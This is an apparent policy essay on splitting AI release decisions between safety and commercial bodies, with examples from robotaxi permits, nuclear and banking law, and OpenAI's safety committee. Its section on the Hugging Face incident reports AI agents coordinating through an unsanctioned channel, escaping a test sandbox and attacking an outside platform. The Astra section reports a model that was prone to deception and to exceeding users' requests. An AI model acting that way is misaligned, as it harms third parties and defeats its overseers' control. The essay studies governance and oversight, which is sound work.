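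Most of this is sensible, but the requirement to show that the problem is solved has a second body decide the DMV's question. If the DMV is satisfied that Cruise's successor has fixed a braking fault and the CPUC's staff are not, the company has no obvious way to settle the disagreement. Baker's own finding supports a narrower point, that the DMV's decision does not show whether the repairs affect the passenger safety plan. A rule confined to that point would leave the braking fault to the DMV and passenger safety to the CPUC. The proposal also sets no deadline for the staff. One of its legal conclusions mentions restoration by staff only for pilots and for deployments with a driver, while the order covers every autonomous carrier. The commissioners should resolve this inconsistency, since Cruise's disputed permit was for driverless deployment.

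The DMV has since gained the power to impose narrower restrictions, so fewer disputes should reach this point. Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, it can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On November 11 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Three of them had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

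Waymo kept operating on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The CPUC's automatic suspension applies when a company loses its permit, and Waymo still had its permit. It's less clear whether the CPUC has a say in Waymo's return to the freeways. A driverless company needs the CPUC's authorisation to serve an *expanded* operating area, and regaining the freeways could arguably count as an expansion. It seems more sensible to treat it as the end of a restriction, so that the DMV, which imposed the restriction alone, can lift it without the CPUC.

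### Airports and cities

A robotaxi company faces a third veto at airports, where the operator decides whether an autonomous service may pick up passengers on its property. The operator can refuse a service that both the DMV and the CPUC have approved, and neither agency can overrule it. Its reserved competence is limited to a place, whereas each state agency decides one kind of question throughout the state.

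Baker would keep that veto and simplify the paperwork around it. For its first airport, a company running a driverless service would have to give CPUC staff the airport's written permission, evidence that its DMV-approved area covers the airport, and a passenger safety plan that addresses the risks there. For later airports, it could instead attest that the existing plan already covers them. If the submission is complete and needs no review of a changed plan, staff *shall* issue the approval notice. This wording prevents the filing requirement from becoming a fourth veto, because staff check only that the submission is complete and have no discretion to reopen the airport's decision.

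Cities can't approve, refuse or adjust a robotaxi service, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). After a Waymo car backed through the crossing gates at a San Diego trolley station, the transit agency could only investigate and report the incident to the DMV. Its board had already voted to oppose any expansion without local oversight. Local emergency officials can still order robotaxis out of an area during an emergency, and the companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes. Britain requires local consent for some automated passenger services.

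If every city had a veto, one council could block a service that people in the next town rely on, and a company would need dozens of approvals to cover a metropolitan area. But the cities' grievance is reasonable, because they know which streets the fire engines use. Giving cities a right to be heard before the DMV sets the operating area would bring in that knowledge without adding a veto.

### A driver in the seat

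Tesla runs a paid ride service in the Bay Area under the name Robotaxi, but it needs neither of the driverless permits because a human sits in the driver's seat. Electrek (2026) quotes Pat Tsen, the CPUC's deputy executive director, as saying that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service". Tesla holds a charter-party carrier permit, the kind a limousine company gets, which does not require it to file the safety reports that Waymo and Zoox must file.

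So the vetoes that apply to a service depend on its classification. California defines an autonomous vehicle by its technology, which must be *capable* of driving without a person's active control or monitoring. A Waymo car with a safety driver is still an autonomous vehicle, because it could drive without one. Tesla (2026) argued in a filing to the CPUC that human-supervised driver assistance systems like its own should stay outside the autonomous vehicle programmes.

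This is reasonable, because a supervising human can catch mistakes, and a state that regulated every car with driver assistance as a robotaxi would have to license a large share of new cars. However, Kothari notes that Tesla also runs a few cars without supervision in Austin, Texas. Unless the software or local conditions differ, it's hard to see why the same technology is capable of driving itself in one state and not in the other. A company that decides how to describe its system can decide which bodies judge it. The rules should therefore reserve the question of classification too, for the safety body or at least for someone other than the applicant.

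### Nuclear power and the problem of motive

American nuclear law has long had one body decide safety and another economics. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the federal government alone regulates the radiation hazards of a nuclear plant. The states keep their traditional powers over electricity, including the power to decide whether they need a new plant, what kind to build and what customers pay. A utility needs approval from both levels of government.

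In 1976 California passed a law that blocked new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities sued, arguing that the law was really a safety rule. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

The Court agreed with the utilities that federal law would override a state ban based on fear of radiation, because such a ban would intrude on the federal government's question. But California gave an economic reason. If nobody could dispose of the waste, spent fuel would pile up at the plants until they had to shut down, and customers would pay for power stations that produced nothing. The Court accepted this reason and saw no conflict with the federal regulator's finding that it was safe to keep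 licensing plants while the waste problem was unsolved. That finding meant that a utility could safely build a plant, but it didn't settle whether building one was worth the money.

The utilities replied that the economic reason was a pretext, and they had some evidence, since California had passed the law during a campaign over a ballot measure on nuclear safety. The Court declined to look for the legislature's true motive, which is hard to establish because legislators vote for the same law for different reasons. The search would also be pointless, because a state that wanted no nuclear plants could refuse each one on economic grounds. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Stevens, thought a state could ban new plants even because of safety fears.

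This approach keeps judges out of an inquiry they do badly, but every state can also learn from it which reason to write down. Vermont's legislature was less careful when it claimed the power to close the Vermont Yankee plant. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), a federal appeals court held that federal law overrode the state's statutes because the legislative record was full of worries about radiological safety. The owner closed the plant the next year anyway, citing its operating costs.

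These cases concern the limits of state law, so they don't apply directly to a company's board and its safety committee, but the same difficulty arises there. If C may refuse for commercial reasons and S for safety reasons, each can describe any refusal in the terms it is allowed to use. This matters more when a body misdescribes a decision to get a system deployed, for example by calling deployment in more hospital wards a pricing question, than when C refuses, since C's refusal usually leaves the system off and the public no worse protected than before.

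The Supreme Court found a cleaner test in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), which concerned a state ban on uranium mining. In the lead opinion, Justice Gorsuch again warned against judging a law by lawmakers' motives and looked instead at the activity the state had regulated. That activity was mining on private land, which federal law had left to the states. Sorting disputes by activity works better than sorting them by motive, because anyone can see which activity a rule covers.

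### British banks

Britain divides the approval of new banks between its two main financial regulators in a way that avoids some of California's paperwork. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, judges whether a bank is financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judges how it treats its customers and behaves in markets. A new bank applies to the PRA, which may grant permission only with the FCA's consent (Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, section 55F). Either regulator can stop the bank from opening, just as either agency in California can stop a robotaxi service, but the bank makes one application and receives one decision.

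The Act also contains what might be called a *primacy clause*, a rule about whose view prevails when two competences conflict. Suppose the FCA wants a weak bank to compensate customers it has misled, and the bill would make the bank collapse and cause other banks to fail. The FCA is acting within its own field, but the consequence falls within the PRA's. Under section 3I, the PRA may direct the FCA not to take a proposed action if the PRA believes that the action may threaten the stability of the financial system or cause a firm to fail in a way that damages the system. The PRA must also believe that the direction is necessary to avoid this. The FCA has no matching power over the PRA.

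The clause is narrow in some useful ways. The PRA can tell the FCA to hold back but can't take over its job, and it has to point to one of a few serious consequences. Thinking that the FCA was being too hard on a bank would not be enough. But the test is the PRA's own opinion, so the body that benefits from the clause also decides whether its conditions are met. The Act softens this by requiring the two regulators to coordinate and to keep a memorandum setting out each one's role in matters of common interest. This gives them a way to settle most boundary questions before the PRA uses section 3I.

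### Can anyone separate safety from commerce?

All these arrangements assume that safety and commercial questions can be separated. A serious objection is that total harm depends on how much C sells as well as on the error rate, which is S's question. If the hospital agent makes two harmful orders in every hundred thousand, it makes 20 a year at a million orders a year and 1,000 at fifty million, with no change in the rate.

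Price and customers change the risk as well. A low price may attract hospitals that have few pharmacists and want the agent to replace them, which would leave nobody to catch its errors. A contract with a children's hospital adds the patients for whom the agent is worst at choosing doses. Conversely, S's condition that a pharmacist check every order costs money, and may determine whether C has a product at all.

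The robotaxi record supports the objection. The DMV found that it could not protect road safety without also controlling the size of a company's fleet, which looks like a business decision. When Cruise's cars were blocking fire engines, the DMV had half of them taken off the road, and it has since acquired a formal power to limit fleets.

The objection shows that safety and commerce can't be divided as subjects, so it's better to write the list as a division of decisions. A rule that gives S "safety" and C "commercial matters" invites a dispute over every contract. California's operating areas instead specify locations, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day, and the company chooses its own routes and customers within those limits. Similarly, S could cap the number of orders a month and set a minimum ratio of pharmacists on duty to orders, without needing any power over the price.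 If C cut the price and attracted a hospital with too few pharmacists, the agent still wouldn't run there.

This works when S knows how a commercial choice leads to harm, but less well when nobody has foreseen the effect. For example, a new payment plan might reward hospitals for accepting the agent's orders unchanged, and pharmacists might stop checking them. The list therefore needs a catch-all, such as a rule that any change that takes the agent outside the conditions S tested goes back to S, however C classifies it. C will find this irritating, and a badly drafted catch-all would send every new contract back for review. Limits that S and C can both measure, such as the share of orders that pharmacists change, would keep the catch-all narrow.

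A primacy clause deals with the remaining conflicts. Section 3I is a better model than a clause that lets S prevail on anything that affects risk, because it specifies which consequences trigger it and only lets one body block the other. Almost everything affects risk, so the broader clause would have S setting prices within a few years. For the hospital agent, a clause modelled on Section 3I might let S stop a commercial decision that it expects to push harmful orders above the agreed threshold, provided it publishes its reasons. C would still choose what to do instead. This favours safety, which seems right for a system that can kill people.

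The bodies may still disagree about what the list means. If S rules on these disputes, its share of the questions is likely to grow, and if the company's chief executive does, S will lose questions when they become expensive for the company. The rulings should come from outside both bodies, such as from a court, a ministry or an arbitrator whom both have accepted in advance. Whoever rules should decide only which body a question belongs to. Otherwise, whichever body expects to lose on the merits will present its complaint as a dispute about the list to get a second hearing.

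Boundary rulings also need a deadline of days or weeks. California's nuclear law passed in 1976, and the Supreme Court ruled on it in 1983. A utility could perhaps tolerate that delay, because a power station takes years to plan, but an AI model would be replaced several times in those seven years. The rules must also specify what happens to the system while a ruling is pending. If S and C disagree about who decides on children's wards, the agent should stay off those wards until the arbitrator rules, but keep working wherever both bodies have already approved it.

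## A safety committee that can stop a release but cannot order one

A list of reserved competences takes foresight to write, and the bodies can still disagree about what it means. A simpler rule lets only C, the commercial body, propose a release and decide whether to go ahead with it. S, the safety body, can refuse the proposal or attach conditions, but it can't propose a release or make C sell anything. A further rule usually limits the reasons S can act on, so S may refuse the hospital agent because it misjudges doses but not because the contract looks like a bad deal.

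### Why the bodies can't give rival orders

S and C cannot give contradictory orders, because S can only accept or refuse a release that C proposes. If C proposes a release and S accepts it, the agent goes onto the wards. If C proposes nothing, or S refuses, the agent stays off. A disagreement therefore always ends in a decision, unless S never replies.

The right to attach conditions helps S more than it appears to. On the ten-step scale, C could get S to accept a new release of almost 6 by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If S can attach conditions, it can reduce that proposal to its ideal of 3. C will still go ahead if 3 covers its costs, and can drop the release if it doesn't.

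The rule about reasons bars the safety committee from trading its approval of one agent for a concession on another, or from holding back a safe agent to win an argument about price.

The arrangement's weakness is that S depends on C for information. C's engineers build the agent, choose most of the tests and decide when S sees the results. While the agent is waiting for approval, S can ask for more evidence if C has supplied too little, and the delay hurts C. S loses that leverage once the agent is on sale, and it never had any over what C does before asking for approval, such as testing the agent on a hospital's live records.

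### OpenAI's committee after October 2025

OpenAI has a committee of this kind, and its terms are partly public because two states negotiated them. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the commercial business at the management level until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The first plan, from December 2024, would have left the nonprofit to run charitable projects with no say over safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware objected to the nonprofit's loss of control, then let a revised plan go ahead in return for a list of commitments.

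Under the revised plan, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and keeps the Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require mitigations (measures to reduce a model's risk), up to and including halting the release. It can do this even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release, so management can't secure a release just by showing that a model passed the company's tests.

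OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) also requires the company and the nonprofit to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. If the committee does nothing, an approval right keeps a release waiting, while a right to halt lets it go ahead. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over new models, which suggests that releases wait for its approval. The contract's terms would settle this, but OpenAI had disclosed none of them by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition's later audit of the agreements.

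The limit on what the committee may consider also applies to the company's directors. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must normally balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter allows them to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity.

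This rules out profit as a reason for a risky release, but not every other reason. OpenAI has long argued that putting AI into many hands makes the world safer. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to that effect. A director could vote for a release on this ground in good faith. A director could also reason that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, which brings money back in as a means to the mission. Outsiders would struggle to prove which reason decided the vote. The Supreme Court recognised this kind of difficulty when utilities asked it to examine the motive behind California's nuclear law.

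It is also unclear whether the committee can recall a model. "Halting the release" plainly covers a launch that hasn't happened. The power to require mitigations might extend to withdrawing a model that customers already use, but neither state's published terms mention withdrawal.

### How a release reaches the committee

OpenAI's main policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is its Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025. Read together with the commitments to the two states, it implies roughly this sequence:

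1. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and write up the results.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own people, judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation to management.
3. Management, meaning the chief executive or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendation and decides whether to release the model.
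4. The Safety and Security Committee reviews the decision. It can accept it, ask for more evidence, require mitigations or halt the release.
5. If the committee doesn't stop the release, management chooses the launch date. It can still decide not to launch.

Only the committee divides the decision in the sense used here, because it can veto a release, while the Safety Advisory Group only advises. But by step 4, everything in the file has passed through people who answer to the chief executive. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations.

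The memorandum improves on this a little. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information that the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they get about safety and security. These are wide rights for an outsider, but they give him access only to what the directors themselves are told. If management doesn't tell the directors about a problem, the chair has no automatic right to hear of it and would have to know enough to ask.

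The internal steps also have a weaker basis than the committee does. Not For Private Gain points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaching that framework. But the framework doesn't assign the Safety Advisory Group the responsibilities in step 2, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally. The Preparedness Framework covers internal use too, but it still doesn't mention that the committee sits within the nonprofit or that it can halt a release the thresholds permit.

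That power mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. At this level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework set no safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI listed safeguards for Astra, including isolated testing and extra monitoring, but Not For Private Gain complains that it was improvising them. OpenAI's committee could at least use its own judgment, whereas a committee limited to checking compliance with the framework would have had no standard to apply.

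### Two delays

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay" twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

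When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The two formal delays are some evidence that it has, though Kolter, in his quoted remarks, doesn't name the models or say how long the delays lasted. The informal delays may matter more, because they suggest that management ordinarily waits for a final review and that the committee can use the wait to get better evidence.

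The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asks only for delays management would accept anyway. A veto can also work without being used, because staff fix problems they expect the committee to find. You therefore can't tell a strong committee from a timid one by counting refusals. A better test would be a case in which management wanted to launch on a certain day, the committee refused, and the delay hurt the business. OpenAI could publish such cases with the commercial details removed.

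### Nine shared directors

The committee belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that grades the restructuring after its first year. If a dispute over a release went to both boards, those nine would be on both sides of it. They owe one set of duties to the mission and another to a company with investors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on the difference, which may help them keep the two roles distinct but won't remove the conflict.

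For most of the year the overlap was greater. The memorandum made Kolter a nonprofit-only director from the start and gave OpenAI a year to add a second. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, the two men run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website.

OpenAI met the requirement on September 9, about seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano. He had led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, and later advised the US government on AI safety. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would be a non-voting observer on the company's board and would also join the Safety and Security Committee.

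Christiano's appointment might not meet the exact wording of California's memorandum, which calls for one *current* nonprofit director, besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. "Current" might mean someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed. Delaware asked only for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. The appointment satisfies the plain purpose of both requests, and a new director with no history on the company's board is arguably more independent than an existing one who steps down from it.

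The critics' stronger complaint is about staff. Committee members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

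OpenAI's agreements address this by requiring the company to give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two can't agree on how much, the nonprofit's board decides. But the nine shared directors would be imposing the cost on a company they also direct, which may explain why no such dispute seems to be publicly known.

The nonprofit also gains financially from the company's growth. In the restructuring it received 26% of the company's stock, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant could bias the committee towards speed. The worry is reasonable, though the committee's members wouldn't receive the money personally, and a charity with its own funds is less likely to need the company's favour. Paying the nonprofit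 in assets unrelated to OpenAI would have avoided the problem, but the company had few such assets to give.

OpenAI has mostly answered such criticism by pointing to its governance structure. The Foundation says that the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI, and that the attorneys general helped strengthen the framework. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when journalists asked for details of the safeguards that would keep the Foundation independent.

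The company also promised to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was not due until late October, and none had been published when Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026. The coalition wanted the report to define "safety and security" and to say when the committee had used its powers. It also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, since the definition could determine whether a decision like that needs approval.

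### The Hugging Face incident

The hardest test of this arrangement came before anyone had asked for a release. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unsanctioned channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

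OpenAI had several warnings. A letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, says agents first broke through OpenAI's internet boundary on May 26, and its security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff who responded in June linked the activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI normally uses software to check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these evaluations.

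Not For Private Gain could not establish what the committee knew about any of this before the attack. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

The power to halt releases was useless here because no model was being released. But the committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and its approval right extends to company actions "relating to safety and security". The definition of such actions is undisclosed, and it matters here. If the decision to resume testing on July 7 was such an action, someone should have taken it to the committee. If it wasn't, the committee's veto doesn't apply at the stage where this harm occurred.

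The incident also shows the limits of the chair's right to information. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' part in the attack only after Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion. A committee that relies on management's briefings can't know what management has missed. The committee could still have learned about the June and July alerts if OpenAI had been required to report every escape from a test environment to it within a day or two, however important or minor the staff thought it was.

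On November 16, 2026, California sued both the company and the Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees it and holds the veto. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

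These are allegations, and OpenAI rejects how they portray it. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had found, and that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the figure of 80 incidents is right, it would be useful to know how many the committee heard about.

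OpenAI has since given outsiders more access to its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four organisations that study AI systems, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, will examine its models and safeguards from inside. Depending on the project, they can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for oversight and for resolving disputes with the assessors. Outside assessors could supply much of what the committee lacks. The committee would gain most if it received their findings directly, before management could summarise them.

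### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to OpenAI as a company. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what users had asked.

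According to these accounts, the cancellation was management's decision, but it is unclear whether the committee demanded it, agreed to it or heard about it later. Under a one-sided veto, management can keep a model off the market without the committee's permission. The cancellation therefore isn't evidence that the committee's veto works, although management may have cancelled because it expected the committee to refuse.

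Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects to a private company making it. In a November 30 essay, reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI itself said that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it called for shared standards under which every developer must show sufficient safeguards before passing a capability threshold. A committee inside one company can stop that company's release, but it can't stop a rival from launching a similar model the next week. Its members will know this when they vote, and a director who cares only about the mission may reasonably wonder how much a refusal achieves.

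### A board that Microsoft bypassed, and a trust that picks directors

OpenAI and its largest partner, Microsoft, had earlier set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that in 2022, without the board's approval, Microsoft began testing a version of its Bing search engine in India that contained an unreleased version of GPT-4 (*OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, 2024). Kokotajlo said that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch after learning of the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and said that the board had approved the test only afterwards.

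A board in that position can veto a release only if the people running the servers choose to ask for its approval. Microsoft had the model and could give users access on its own, and calling the exercise a test probably made it easier not to ask. A technical lock would help, such as deployment software that blocks access from outside the company until the safety body has signed off. It would also help to define release by who can use the system, because the people in India were using a search engine even though Microsoft called the exercise a test.

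Anthropic instead gives outsiders influence over who runs the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a majority of the board. The trustees don't approve individual models. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, but the Trust's right to elect directors comes from the company's charter, not the policy.

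If the trustees think a release is reckless, they can't block it, though they can elect different directors later. This is too slow to stop a particular model, but over several years it may do more for safety than a veto would, because the directors choose the chief executive, and a chief executive who cares about safety makes hundreds of decisions that no committee reviews. However, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent.

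### Binding or advisory

OpenAI's design resembles the contract with an outside board that Schuett and his co-authors described, except that the nonprofit also appoints the company's directors. If the company ignored a refusal, the nonprofit could sue it or replace its directors, but the directors who sit on both boards would have to act against themselves. The attorneys general, as an outside check, can act if the nonprofit neglects its duties, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under California's memorandum.

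The case for a binding veto is that companies can ignore advice exactly when it is expensive to follow. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, may reject a recommendation against a launch from the company's Safety Advisory Group, however good it is.

The main objection to a veto is that it gives whoever appoints the committee a strong reason to choose agreeable members. A company can tolerate an outspoken critic on an advisory board, because the worst she can do is resign in public protest. It has much more to lose if her vote can block a product worth billions. A committee chosen for agreeableness would be less inclined to use its veto, and the public may be worse off than with a powerless board that speaks its mind.

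OpenAI's history offers some support for this. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Dismissing a chief executive is much more drastic than delaying a model, but the episode made it fairly clear to anyone choosing future directors that those who use their power against management can lose their seats.

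Christiano's appointment is evidence on the other side. OpenAI put a prominent critic of the industry's safety efforts, including its own, on a committee that can halt its releases. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been a public relations move during an uproar. Even if it was, he has the same vote, and he would be awkward to remove. But that motive would suggest that companies appoint critics more readily under public pressure, so the committee's quality may depend on how recently something has gone wrong.

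The obvious remedy is to stop the company from choosing its own overseers. German company law partly does this. A German stock corporation has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the managers, and nobody may sit on both. The supervisory board can't run the company, but certain kinds of transaction need its consent. Lawmakers could add the release of a dangerous model to those transactions, giving the board a one-sided veto much like OpenAI's. The ban on dual membership would force nine of the Foundation's eleven directors to give up one of their seats.

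Copying the German system wouldn't be enough. Shareholders, and in large companies employees too, elect the supervisory board, and its members must serve the company's interests. A safety committee would need a rule like OpenAI's that members may consider only the mission. The German board also relies heavily on what managers report. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist, and its supervisory board had not uncovered the fraud.

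A less drastic option is a law that requires every developer of the most powerful models to have a safety committee on its board. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, moves in this direction. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). OpenAI says its embedded assessors also support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and a requirement to have a committee is weak unless it specifies the committee's powers, since a committee that reads a quarterly report but cannot halt a launch would meet it.

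American banking shows what a compulsory committee can and can't do. Since the 2008 financial crisis, large bank holding companies have had to have a board risk committee with an independent chair. They must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive, so that bad news can reach the board without going through management. Silicon Valley Bank had the committee but went about eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer, and it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks.

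An AI company could do the equivalent by having its head of safety testing report to the committee as well as to the chief executive, and by requiring the committee's consent before anyone dismisses that person. The committee would also need a few technical staff of its own to rerun important tests. Their salaries would cost very little compared with training a frontier model. It is harder to persuade management to let people who don't work for it examine an unfinished model when the model is performing badly.

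## Suspensive vetoes: refusals that delay and can be overridden

A refusal doesn't have to be final to change a release. Under a suspensive veto, S, the safety body, can hold up the hospital agent but can't keep it off the wards for good if C, the commercial body, persists and meets certain conditions. (The two delays that OpenAI's committee formally requested were different, because the committee could have halted those releases outright.)

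The simplest suspensive veto expires after a fixed time. If S refuses in writing before its review period ends, C must wait, say, six months, and may then release the agent unchanged. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, can delay most bills in this way.

Other refusals last until a stated majority votes to override them, and if that never happens, they stand. S files an objection, and C's board or some wider group votes on whether to override it. Germany's Bundesrat, where the state governments are represented, can object to many federal bills on these terms.

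A refusal can also stand until a higher body reviews it. The refusing body must send the reviewer its reasons and evidence, and the delay ends when the reviewer lifts or confirms the refusal. The EU AI Act applies this rule to national restrictions on risky AI systems.

### What a delay is worth

S can't order C to change the agent, but C may agree to a change to avoid the wait. Suppose the agent is worth *V* to C if sales start today, and each month of waiting leaves only a fraction *δ* of that value. After *T* months the agent is worth V · δ^T. If the change S wants would cost C an amount *K*, C should accept it when the change costs less than the delay:

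K < V(1 − δ^T).

Suppose the agent is worth €48 million and S wants a pharmacist to check every order for a child, which would cost C €8 million over the agent's life (both figures are invented). The table shows the most expensive change C would accept at three levels of impatience.

| Value lost per month of waiting | Two-month delay | Six-month delay | Twelve-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €1.0 million | €2.8 million | €5.5 million |
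| 5% | €4.7 million | €12.7 million | €22.1 million |
| 10% | €9.1 million | €22.5 million | €34.4 million |

A company that loses 1% a month would wait through even a year's delay rather than pay for the pharmacists. At 5% a month, it would pay to avoid a six-month delay but not a two-month one, and at 10% it would pay to avoid either. Impatience here covers anything that makes waiting expensive, such as rivals about to launch or a shortage of cash.

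The political scientists George Tsebelis and Jeannette Money give impatience a central role in *Bicameralism* (1997), their study of two-chamber parliaments. One of their main cases is France, where a bill shuttles between the National Assembly and the Senate, and the government can eventually give the Assembly the last word. The Senate can't win the final vote, but it can still get changes when the government is in a hurry. In bargaining models of this kind, two sides that know how impatient the other is settle at once. Delays tend to come from misjudgment, for example if S takes a patient company for an impatient one and asks for too much.

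S's willingness to accept delay also matters. In the earlier example, a sound hospital agent would prevent ten deaths a year, so delaying it by six months would mean about five more deaths. A conscientious safety body will be reluctant to carry out its threat unless it really doubts the agent, and C may know this.

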